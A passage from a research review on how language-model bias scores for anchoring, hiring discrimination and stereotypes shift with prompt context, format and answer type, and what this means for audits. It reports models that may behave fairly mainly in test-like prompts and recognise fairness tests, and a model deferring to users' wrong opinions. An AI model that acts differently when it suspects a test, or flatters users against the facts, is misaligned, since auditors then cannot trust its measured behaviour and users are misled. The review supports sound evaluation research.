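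These percentages can't be compared directly with the hiring results because they are not gaps between matched prompts. An answer unrelated to the bias also counts as resisting it, so some of the improvement could come from longer prompts producing more irrelevant answers.

Knipper and colleagues suggest that context can distract a model from a misleading number, and that a clear task and a request for objectivity encourage it to examine the options. They think context worsened overattribution by drawing attention to the part of the scenario that triggers the bias. In one example, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable, and the user can either ask if something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit. More detail about the encounter may make the irritability harder to ignore.

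The results for representativeness partly support this. Context alone increased the bias, but the bias fell below its original level once the prompt listed steps. However, the same kind of steps made overattribution worse. Each level changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which details were responsible.

The type of question may help to explain why detail reduced most of these biases but increased the gaps in hiring. In Knipper and colleagues' scenarios, a model can find the unbiased answer by reading one prompt carefully. If the question is which of two people is a therapist, for instance, it can answer that either could be. With a single CV, accepting and rejecting the applicant may both be reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares the decisions under different names, so a model told to be fair has no clear mistake to correct.

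A description of company culture may also make the standard for a good applicant vaguer. The model has to judge how well someone would fit in, so it could count the same military career in favour of Tamika Williams and against Todd Baker. Replacing Meta's culture text with an equally long list of required skills would test this. If the racial gap shrank while the acceptance rate stayed the same, the vague standard would be a likely cause of the gap.

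## Why would the same model be more biased in one context than in another?

No single explanation fits all the results. Editing a model's internal signals for race almost eliminates a racial gap in hiring, so those signals help cause the gap. It is still unclear why a realistic prompt gives those signals more influence. More reasoning weakens some biases and leaves others unchanged.

The table lists five possible explanations. Several could apply to the same result.

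| Explanation | How a context would change a bias | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model writes what a person in that role or setting would probably write | A novice role brings novices' errors, and an expert role brings experts' errors |
| Reasoning | Some prompts lead the model to work through the problem before it answers | More reasoning reduces the bias even if the context stays the same |
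| Training coverage | The model has learned fair answers to familiar test questions, but not to other wording | Bias is small in prompts that resemble tests and larger in unfamiliar ones |
| Inference about the reader | The model adjusts its answer to whoever seems to be asking | Bias changes with the reader even if the task and the model's role stay the same |
| Chance variation | Any change of wording moves the answers a little | Meaningless rewording changes the bias as much as the context does, in no consistent direction |

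### Imitation

Language models first learn from a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them on examples of good responses to instructions. If models pick up biases by imitating people, they probably do so during pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or instruction data has more influence on a model's biases. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's usual instruction data as well as their own, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so the groups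 overlapped heavily, but versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

Instruction data can still change the size of a bias considerably. Before instruction tuning, neither T5 nor OLMo had much tendency to judge valid arguments by how believable their conclusions were. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 on this bias and OLMo scored −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues argue that instruction tuning brings out tendencies that pretraining already created. If they are right, this explains why two models differ, but it doesn't explain why the same model is more biased in one context than in another, since its pretraining is the same in both.

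Experiments with personas test the imitation explanation more directly, and they only partly support it. Bini and colleagues found that the role of a retail investor made answers about preferences less rational, as the explanation predicts, but did not add errors about probability, which real novices often make. The explanation also does not predict that an expert role will remove a bias, because human experts have biases too, and a model that faithfully imitated a judge, for example, would still be vulnerable to anchoring.

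### More reasoning, mixed results

Bini and colleagues found only a correlation between their investor roles and reasoning. Studies that compare models with and without reasoning provide better evidence, but their results conflict.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave eleven models 100 questions. Some asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than 2,500, and then asked for an estimate. Others mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, before asking for an estimate of something else, such as the weight of a pelican. The smallest model showed clear anchoring most often, on 60.5% of questions, and the two reasoning models showed it least often (22.0% for Qwen3-235B with its thinking mode on and 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1). But both reasoning models are large,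 and GPT-4o came close without a reasoning mode (27.3%), so size may account for much of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make two smaller models reason more. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to think carefully did not reduce anchoring. A two-step prompt, which had the model set a standard for its answer before answering, lowered its share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same prompt reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions but increased it on those with irrelevant numbers, so the total hardly changed.

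*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by matching each reasoning model with a similar model that did not reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with its thinking switched off. Across six biases in 30 management scenarios, the average bias was slightly larger with reasoning in all four model families, but the overall difference of 0.03, on a scale with a maximum of 1, could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) when reasoning, and was no less biased than when it did not reason.

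The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of much longer reasoning. Kraishan raised the thinking limit to as much as 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens regardless of the limit, and two other models often ignored it.

The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. In one anchoring scenario from the benchmark that Kraishan used, a manager has to decide whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget, and then how much to allocate. There is no correct percentage to work out, whereas a model can reason towards the weight of a pelican. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a thinking mode also reduced the overly kind survey answers that Li, Wang and colleagues studied, and those survey questions involve little calculation.

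Drawing attention to the anchor may slightly reduce its effect. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the effect fell on all five anchoring questions. The average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Editing out race and gender

The clearest evidence from inside a model comes from the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which adding details about Meta to the prompt produced racial and gender gaps. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a new set of activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that carries information about race and gender, and neutralised it. For race, the edit works like this:

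1. Run the model on invented scenarios, such as decisions about loans, in which some of the people are White and others Black. At each layer, calculate the average activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations that runs from one group to the other. Adjust it so that numbers which always vary a lot do not dominate, and scale it to a length of 1.
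3. Find where each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint.
4. As the model reads a real CV, move its activations to the midpoint along this direction, at every layer and every token. Leave everything else about them unchanged.

If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction, *b* the midpoint and *v·u* the activation's position along the direction, then:

edited *v* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

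In an invented example, the average activation is 7 for White people and 3 for Black people, so the midpoint is 5. The edit moves one CV's activation from 6.5 to 5 and another's from 2 to 5, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the two CVs apart. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender at the same time. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

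The table shows the gaps when the prompt includes details about Meta, averaged over the four instructions against bias. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black applicants or women.

| Gap in percentage points | Race, before → after | Gender, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
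| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 |

Individual results vary around these averages. With one of the four instructions, Mistral went from favouring Black applicants by 14.4 points to favouring White applicants by 3.2 points.

The edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 54% to 67%, with increases for both races, so greater leniency may account for part of the reduction in its racial gap. Leniency can't explain the result for Mistral, which lost its racial gap even though its acceptance rate fell from 40% to 33%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B and by about one point or less in the other models.

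### Did the models learn to be fair only in tests?

The edit shows that the models' signals for race contribute to the gap, but it doesn't explain why they matter more when the prompt describes Meta. If training coverage is the reason, the models have learned to disregard race in short, familiar prompts but not in longer ones. Alternatively, the models may be biased in both cases, and the bare test's higher acceptance rates may hide the bias.

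The detailed results give some support to the idea of a hidden bias. Karvonen and Marks tested yes-or-no decisions by seven models with four instructions each, giving 28 combinations. With Meta's details in the prompt, the models favoured Black applicants in all 28. With the bare prompt, they favoured Black applicants in 18 and White applicants in 4, and showed no gap in 6. Most of the gaps with the bare prompt were tiny, and the combinations are not independent because they use the same CVs. Still, the models seem to have tended to favour Black applicants even before the researchers added any details.

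Karvonen and Marks found similar evidence in an exploratory analysis. They searched the models' activations for features related to race or gender that influenced the yes-or-no answer. Models with more of these features tended to show more bias in the realistic setting, even if they had appeared fair in the bare test. They warn that the pattern could be a coincidence, because they had few models and many ways to analyse the data.

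The best evidence for the training coverage explanation is still Gao and Kreiss's finding that the words "Gender Bias Test:" can sharply reduce a bias score. Itzhak and colleagues found that changing the instruction data had a limited effect on the overall pattern of biases, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because that data was for general use and not designed to teach fairness.

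### Where a user's opinion takes over

Wang and colleagues worked out which answer Llama 3.1 8B would favour if it stopped at each of its 32 layers, to find where in the network a user's wrong opinion prevails. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. When the user had given no opinion, it developed a preference for the correct answer between layers 16 and 19. When the user had given a wrong opinion, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer was ahead from about layer 19. The model therefore did not seem to settle on the right answer and then abandon it.

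The researchers also tested whether the activations caused the agreement by copying them from one run to another. Activations from a run without an opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and activations from a run with an opinion raised agreement to 47% where the user had stated none. But they copied the activations at layer 32, the last layer, which is close to copying the answer itself. Copying them at layer 19 would better test whether the user's opinion starts to dominate at that layer.

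Anchoring seems to begin in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues ran the same Llama model on ten anchored questions, ran it again with disrupted prompts, and then restored parts of the original activations to see how much of the first answer returned. Restoring activations for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" made a difference only in layers before the middle of the network. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, and suggest that other information can dilute it during reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions without clear anchoring.

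Huang and colleagues examined the activations at the anchor itself, while Wang and colleagues tracked the emerging answer, so their results don't show that anchoring is an early process and sycophancy a late one. By the middle layers, the anchor's influence may already have spread to later words, where it could still affect the answer.

### Inference about the reader

Wang and colleagues also found that "I believe" changed the activations in the final layers more than "they believe" did. In the Llama experiment, shifting the model's estimate of a user's education changed how often it deferred to the user. Together, these results suggest that a model's answer can depend on who seems to be reading it.

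The evidence is weaker when the model would have to guess the writer's identity from their style. Van Koevering and Field trained simple detectors on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 5, the detectors could distinguish requests with wording more common among women from more direct requests with 98.8% accuracy, and typical women's sign-off names from men's with 71.7% accuracy. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model may use wording as a proxy for gender.

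However, a detector can reach that accuracy by picking up words such as "maybe" and "we", so the accuracy doesn't show that the model has inferred the writer's gender. Van Koevering and Field also conclude that wording and names occupy largely separate directions in the activations. Some overlap would be likely if the model inferred gender from both. A direct test would be to train a detector only on names and see whether it also classified the two styles as male and female.

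### How much could be chance?

The four instructions against bias in the hiring experiment had the same purpose, but the racial gap varied widely between them. With Meta's details, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 9.6 points in GPT-4o and from 4.1 to 14.9 in Mistral. A study that used only one of these instructions could have found a negligible bias or a serious one. Not all of this variation is due to wording, because the instructions also differ in content and each result comes from little more than 100 CVs.

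Chance could therefore explain much of the difference in size between two gaps, but it does not easily explain why the gaps consistently favoured the same group. If the company details had only added random variation, some of the 28 gaps would probably have favoured White applicants.

Chance during training can also change the size of a model's biases. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, although averages over the seeds were more stable. When a persona reduces a bias in one model and increases it in another, the difference could therefore be due to chance in training.

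### Anchoring, accountability and stakes in people

Experience gives people little protection from anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, students and estate agents toured a house and estimated its value, and both groups gave higher estimates when the list price was higher. More recently, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reported an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents, meaning their estimates differed by about two-thirds of the gap between the high and low list prices. But a list price may contain information about a house, so giving it some weight can be reasonable.

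In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had experienced legal professionals throw dice to determine a prosecutor's sentencing demand, so the number contained no information about the crime. The professionals still chose sentences closer to that number, and neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that misleading numbers also influenced trial judges, in studies of more than 600 judges in three countries.

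Having to justify a decision can reduce or increase bias. *If you judge, investigate!* (2016) reports that responsibility made legal experts less likely to favour information that confirmed their existing view. But in the energy-law experiment that Pate and colleagues repeated with models, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The effect may depend on whether people have to defend how they reached a decision or which side they are on.

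Large rewards make people work harder without making them much less biased. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that test for anchoring, neglect of background probabilities and two other reasoning errors. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical month's income in the group. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% more time on the problems, but their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. They did significantly better on only one task, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that many of the students did not know how to solve the problems, so extra effort could not help much.

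### Similar errors can have different causes

Models resemble people most closely in anchoring. Huang and colleagues measured it with higher-or-lower questions. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6 on their index, and the eleven models scored between 0.28 and 0.62. All seven models that Kraishan tested also anchored in the same direction as people.

The same seven models did not resemble people on every bias. Framing had the opposite effect on them. This may depend on the test, since Zhang, Cui and colleagues found a pattern closer to the human one, with more negative advice when the prompt described the odds as a loss. Three other biases also went in the opposite direction from people's in all seven models, although five questions per bias were too few to be sure of this.

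Even a close match would not show that people and models make an error for the same reason. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that a high sentencing demand brought incriminating arguments to mind more easily, which could explain the longer sentences. A model might be anchored in a similar way, or it might have learned from human writing that estimates tend to be close to numbers mentioned just before them.

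The same caution applies to stakes. The students in Nairobi spent longer on the problems because they could keep the money, but a model told about a bonus only gets another sentence in its prompt. If the bonus doesn't change the model's bias, the reason may not be the same as it was for the students.

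## Can a bias measured in one context predict the bias in another?

A test in one context can show that a model has a bias, but it rarely predicts how large the bias will be in another context or which of several similar models will be least biased there. The direction of a bias is more likely to stay the same, although it can reverse when the answer format changes.

Which features of a bias must stay the same across contexts depends on how the test results will be used. A regulator may only need the direction to stay the same, to know which group a model disfavours. A company deciding whether a bias is small enough to accept also needs its size to stay the same, and a buyer comparing models needs their ranking to stay the same. In the survey experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, the bias had the same direction in models' own answers as in their predictions of other people's answers, but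 its size differed. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, a bare test did little to predict the gaps that appeared once the prompt described an employer.

### A simple model of transfer

The bias of a model *m* in a context *c* can be written as the sum of four parts:

bias(*m*, *c*) = M(*m*) + C(*c*) + I(*m*, *c*) + noise

C is the average bias of all the models in that context. M is how much more or less biased a model is than the others, averaged over contexts. I is the part of the bias specific to that model in that context, and noise is the variation between repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a longer equation of the same kind for benchmark scores.

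In an invented example, three models favour the same group of job applicants by the following margins, in percentage points. Researchers ran each test enough times to make noise negligible.

| Invented figures | Bare question | Chat | CV screening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Model C | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Model A has the lowest average gap and the smallest gap in two of the three contexts, but a company that chose it to screen CVs would get the most biased of the three models for that task. Model A's average is two points below the overall average of 6, so its M is −2. C for screening is 8. Adding M and C gives a predicted gap of 6 points, but the actual gap is 10, so I for model A in screening is +4. For models B and C, I in screening is −2.

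If the term I were always zero, screening would add four points to every model's gap on the bare question, so a researcher could measure that increase in a few models and apply it to the rest. The models' ranking would also stay the same, provided that no model's bias switched to favour the other group.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that a researcher can't separate I from noise with only one run per combination. Repeating the same prompt solves that problem but doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that when models grade language learners, a quirk of one model with one prompt recurs in every run, so consistent scores show only that the result holds for that model and prompt.

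### Conversations and prompt formats

Weerasekara and colleagues placed a neutral message before their questions, and its effect on models' cognitive biases ranged from an increase of 0.086 in Llama 3.1 8B to a decrease of 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As a result, Haiku went from fifth least biased of the eight models to least biased, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order. The three most biased models were the same with and without the message, so the ranking in one condition still partly predicted the ranking in the other.

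Some biases also transferred better than others. The neutral message strongly affected the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) and favouritism towards one's own group, but had almost no effect on anchoring or confirmation bias. When the earlier message was itself biased, it did not selectively bring out the same bias in the model. All these scores leave out direction, so they can't be used to tell whether a bias reversed. They would also rise if the model's answers merely became more erratic.

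Even small changes of format can alter a ranking. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) used ten prompt formats to test 26 small open models on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model must say which of them was the secretary or answer that there isn't enough information. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters.

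On gender questions with too little information to answer, the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage that go against the stereotype. A model's highest and lowest scores across formats differed by 2.5 to 21.8 points, depending on the model. Hida and colleagues compared the formats' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between pairs of formats ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, which means that, ignoring ties, two formats put 72% to 89% of pairs of models in the same order. On questions where the text did give the answer, the lowest tau was −0.09, so for that pair of formats, the ranking in one was useless for predicting the ranking in the other. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the lowest tau to just over 0.5 for both types of question.

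Gan and colleagues found more stable rankings in eight newer models, as long as the task stayed the same. With four of their five wordings, at most one of the 28 pairs of models was ordered differently from the overall ranking, and with the fifth, four pairs were. But when they turned the same 200 stereotypes into four kinds of test, such as a choice between two sentences or a question about a short story, nine pairs changed order at least once. Rewording a question seems to change a ranking less than changing the task does.

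### Simple tests and realistic tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether simple tests identify the model that will be least biased in realistic use. The simple tests included completing a phrase such as "accountant is" and working out whom a pronoun refers to. For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to enter one of 40 occupations, user profiles for product designers, and short exercises for people learning English. One of the three bias measures was how much more often a character's gender fitted the stereotype of the occupation than went against it.

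Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13B model was the least biased on all three simple measures. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, whereas a model chosen at random would be the least biased in three on average. The results for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar. The realistic tasks also gave different results from one another, so a test on bedtime stories would not have identified the best model for writing user profiles. The study tested only a few old models, and its prompts did not come from real users, but it shows that a realistic test is not enough if it represents the wrong use.

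In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) also found that tests rank models differently. They ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. Eight tests detected bias, and in the other two the models almost always gave a neutral answer. Agreement among the eight tests on the order of the models was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance.

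The table gives scores for four of the models on three of the tests. A positive score means a bias that favours men or fits gender stereotypes, and a negative score means a bias that favours women.

| Bias score | Invented personas | Pronoun test (WinoBias) | Forced hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
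| MiMo V2.5 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Judged by distance from zero, GPT-5.2 was much less biased than Mistral Large on the first two tests and much more biased on the third, but the gap between their scores was similar on all three (0.59, 0.72 and 0.62). Compared with writing personas, the forced choice moved both models' scores towards women by about the same amount, which took Mistral Large to zero and GPT-5.2 well past it. This shared shift was enough to reverse their ranking. Qwen3-235B and MiMo V2.5 scored almost the same on the first two tests but were 0.86 apart on the third, so something specific to each model in that context must have mattered. Part of that difference could be noise, since the hiring test had only 12 questions.

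The average direction of the bias also changed with the form of the answer. Models invented personas that fitted gender stereotypes, but favoured women when they had to choose between equal candidates. For social class, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced choices, while their invented personas remained mildly stereotyped.

Guey and colleagues considered whether the rankings disagreed only because each test was noisy. The models are so similar that most tests gave different rankings on different halves of their questions. Adding six weaker models made some tests more reliable, but the rankings still differed between tests. The researchers think the tests probably measure different things. The evidence is limited, because at least four of the six tests in that comparison were still very unreliable, and the two best tests were not included.

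*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) supports their explanation. Model rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on different benchmarks. Across a wider range of AI benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, that widely used methods rank models differently.

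### Judging people separately or side by side

Comparing people directly can increase a bias without changing its direction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They generally rated the standard version more favourably even when given one tweet at a time, and the gap usually widened when they were shown both. In DeepSeek-V3, it grew by 52% on average, measured relative to how much the gaps varied between pairs. Some other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

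*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that the direction of a bias can change as well. The benchmark contains 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that suggest the requester's race and gender. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several requests together, and divided $10,000 among those requests.

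When the models rated requests one at a time, they favoured Black claimants over White ones by 0.09 points, Hispanic claimants by 0.06 and Asian claimants by 0.05. When they ranked requests, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White ones. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions lower, which was not quite significant, and Black claimants were at no disadvantage. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and both effects are tiny. A difference of 0.067 positions means moving down one place in about one ranking in fifteen.

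Lukk also compared obvious tests with disguised ones. In the obvious tests, the requests in a set differed only in the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount. In the disguised tests, the requests also described different situations, and the average racial gap was $121, up from $36 in the obvious tests. Some of that rise may be noise, because the figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Random differences therefore add to the average instead of cancelling out, and there are none when everyone receives the same amount.

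### Does the reversal extend to hiring, lending and medicine?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked applications in groups of four. The main ranking test was disguised and used applications of varying quality. The 36 planned comparisons covered three fields, three types of answer, and Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

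A non-significant result can mean that a gap is tiny or that the test could not detect it. To distinguish these, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap above a chosen limit. Their limits, taken from FairFund-Bench, were 0.090 points for rating and 0.067 positions for ranking.

| Possible effect | What the data show |
|---|---|
| A rating advantage for Black applicants as large as in FairFund-Bench | Ruled out in all three fields |
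| A smaller rating advantage | Possible: 0.047 points in hiring, 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage |
| A ranking gap of 0.067 positions in hiring | Ruled out for Black applicants; any gap is probably below 0.052 |
| A ranking gap of 0.067 positions in lending or triage | Inconclusive; the tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 |
| A reversal between rating and ranking in hiring | No sign of one, but the direct test was too imprecise to rule it out |

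The two studies' rating results are compatible, although the advantage in hiring was about half the published size and appeared in four of the five models. The ranking result for hiring depends on extra data, which the researchers disclose they collected after seeing an inconclusive first result. The two studies' ranking results also conflict less than they seem to. The limit of 0.067 came from the penalty for Asian claimants, but the equivalence test compared Black and White applicants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The planned comparisons found no significant penalty for Asian applicants either, but that alone does not rule out a small one.

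Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the five models on Lukk's original requests. Both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant. They suggest that something about those requests may cause the reversal. Another possible explanation is that their ranking prompt allowed ties. Ties alone are unlikely to explain the result, because the models never used them in the disguised sets. However, the applications in those sets differed in quality, which gave the models reasons to rank them.

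The study helps to explain the equal payments in FairFund-Bench. The models always declared a tie when four applications were identical except for the names, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal treatment may therefore be a sensible response to equal applications rather than special caution about race. But the models also described both kinds of set as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the ties could also be due to evaluation awareness.

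Listing an application first improved the applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest apparent effect of race or gender, though the difference between the two effects was not significant. If a test always lists one group first, the effect of order could look like discrimination.

### A gap that disappears when ties are allowed

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows that measured bias can depend heavily on whether a model may call two candidates equal. The CVs in the study differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. When nine open models had to choose one CV from each pair, a comparison with Anglo candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning that one group was chosen 39% as often as the other. When the models could declare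 a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. When they scored CVs out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points.

Chen and Xiao call the forced-choice gap spurious. They found that models often chose whichever CV came first and preferred CVs with more content. But a preference for the first CV cannot favour one group if both groups come first equally often. A forced choice can also turn a tiny preference into a large gap, because a model that rates one candidate a hundredth of a point higher may choose that candidate every time.

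Whether such a gap matters depends on how the model is used. If an employer interviews everyone above a certain score, a difference of 0.13 points will rarely change who gets an interview. If an employer has one vacancy and asks the model to pick the best applicant, the model faces a forced choice again, and the gap could affect real applicants. The test with ties is a better guide to the first use and the test without ties to the second, so the former does not correct the latter.

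### When context ought to matter

Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since a model should write differently for a novel than for a court. Basu and Chakraborty describe bias as a relation between a model, a context and the evaluator's standpoint. On this view, a bias score that changes between contexts may show that the model is responding appropriately.

Distinguishing a model's answers from its bias resolves part of this objection. A model can adapt its answers to the context without becoming more biased, as long as the answers to both matched prompts change in the same way.

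The objection is stronger when the context makes a detail relevant. A patient's sex should not affect whether a clinic answers a complaint, but it may affect which diagnosis is most likely. Two prompts that differ only in the patient's sex would then be matched in the first context but not in the second. Researchers have to decide whether the detail is relevant in each context before they call a gap a bias.

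Basu and Chakraborty suggest giving people the same prompts to see which changes are reasonable. This would show where models differ from people, but it can't settle what is fair, because people have biases too. In FairFund-Bench, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as losing a job, than to people who had caused it themselves. This effect was consistent across models and types of answer, so it transfers far better than the racial gaps. It also matches how people judge who deserves help, but whether it is a bias depends on whether people's responsibility for their hardship should affect how much help they get.

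Models also don't need to be equally stable in every respect. Basu and Chakraborty suggest requiring low sensitivity to the features that vary in actual use. For a company that serves only one country, a change in bias between countries matters little, but a change between formal and casual messages could matter a great deal.

### What a useful measurement needs

The best way to find out how a model will behave in a particular use is to test it in that use. A company could take a sample of real prompts from its own records, remove users' private details, and create matched versions by changing one detail at a time. The test should keep the product's system prompt, documents and answer format, so if the product ranks applicants, the model should also rank them in the test.

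A bias test can cover many contexts without using more prompts. Gan and colleagues compared ways to estimate a model's average bias across 360 prompt templates from 200 answers. With a single template, the estimate was wrong by 10.6 percentage points on average, and 20.6% of pairs of models were ranked in the wrong order. With the same number of answers spread at random over all the templates, the errors fell to 1.9 points and 4.8%. These errors were measured against the average for the researchers' own templates, so a company would have to choose contexts that reflect how people use its product.

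Each context also needs some identical repeats and paraphrase controls that contain the same cases. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points compared with White ones. However, the Black names in the sample happened to have weaker applications, and the effect was −0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

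Evaluators should report results separately for each context, because an average can hide a serious problem in a rarely used one. Suppose the company in the invented example uses its model for chat 90% of the time and for CV screening 10% of the time. Weighted by use, model A has an average gap of 2.8 points, compared with 6.9 for B and 8.9 for C. The average favors A even though A has a gap of 10 points in screening, where the answer can keep someone from getting a job.

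Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately as well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced hiring choice in the gender test but answered most of those about social class. Counting refusals as unbiased answers would have hidden this difference.

The worst result deserves particular attention, but it is usually an overestimate. If a model's true gap is 5 points in each of ten contexts, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the largest of the ten measured gaps will be about 8 points on average. Researchers should measure the worst context again with new cases before relying on the figure. Ranking similar models reliably takes even more data. Guey and colleagues estimate that it would take about 38 questions instead of 12 in their hiring test, and about 1,000 instead of 32 in another test.

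Any change to the model or the system prompt calls for a new test, even a change meant to reduce bias. Hida and colleagues tried 12 instructions against stereotyping and found that the most effective one depended on the prompt format. In Gemma 2 2B, switching from one format to another partly reversed the instructions' ranking. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same rating. This reduced the dialect gap for about half the traits when the prompt contained one tweet, but when it contained both versions, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but editing the system prompt can make an audit out of date.
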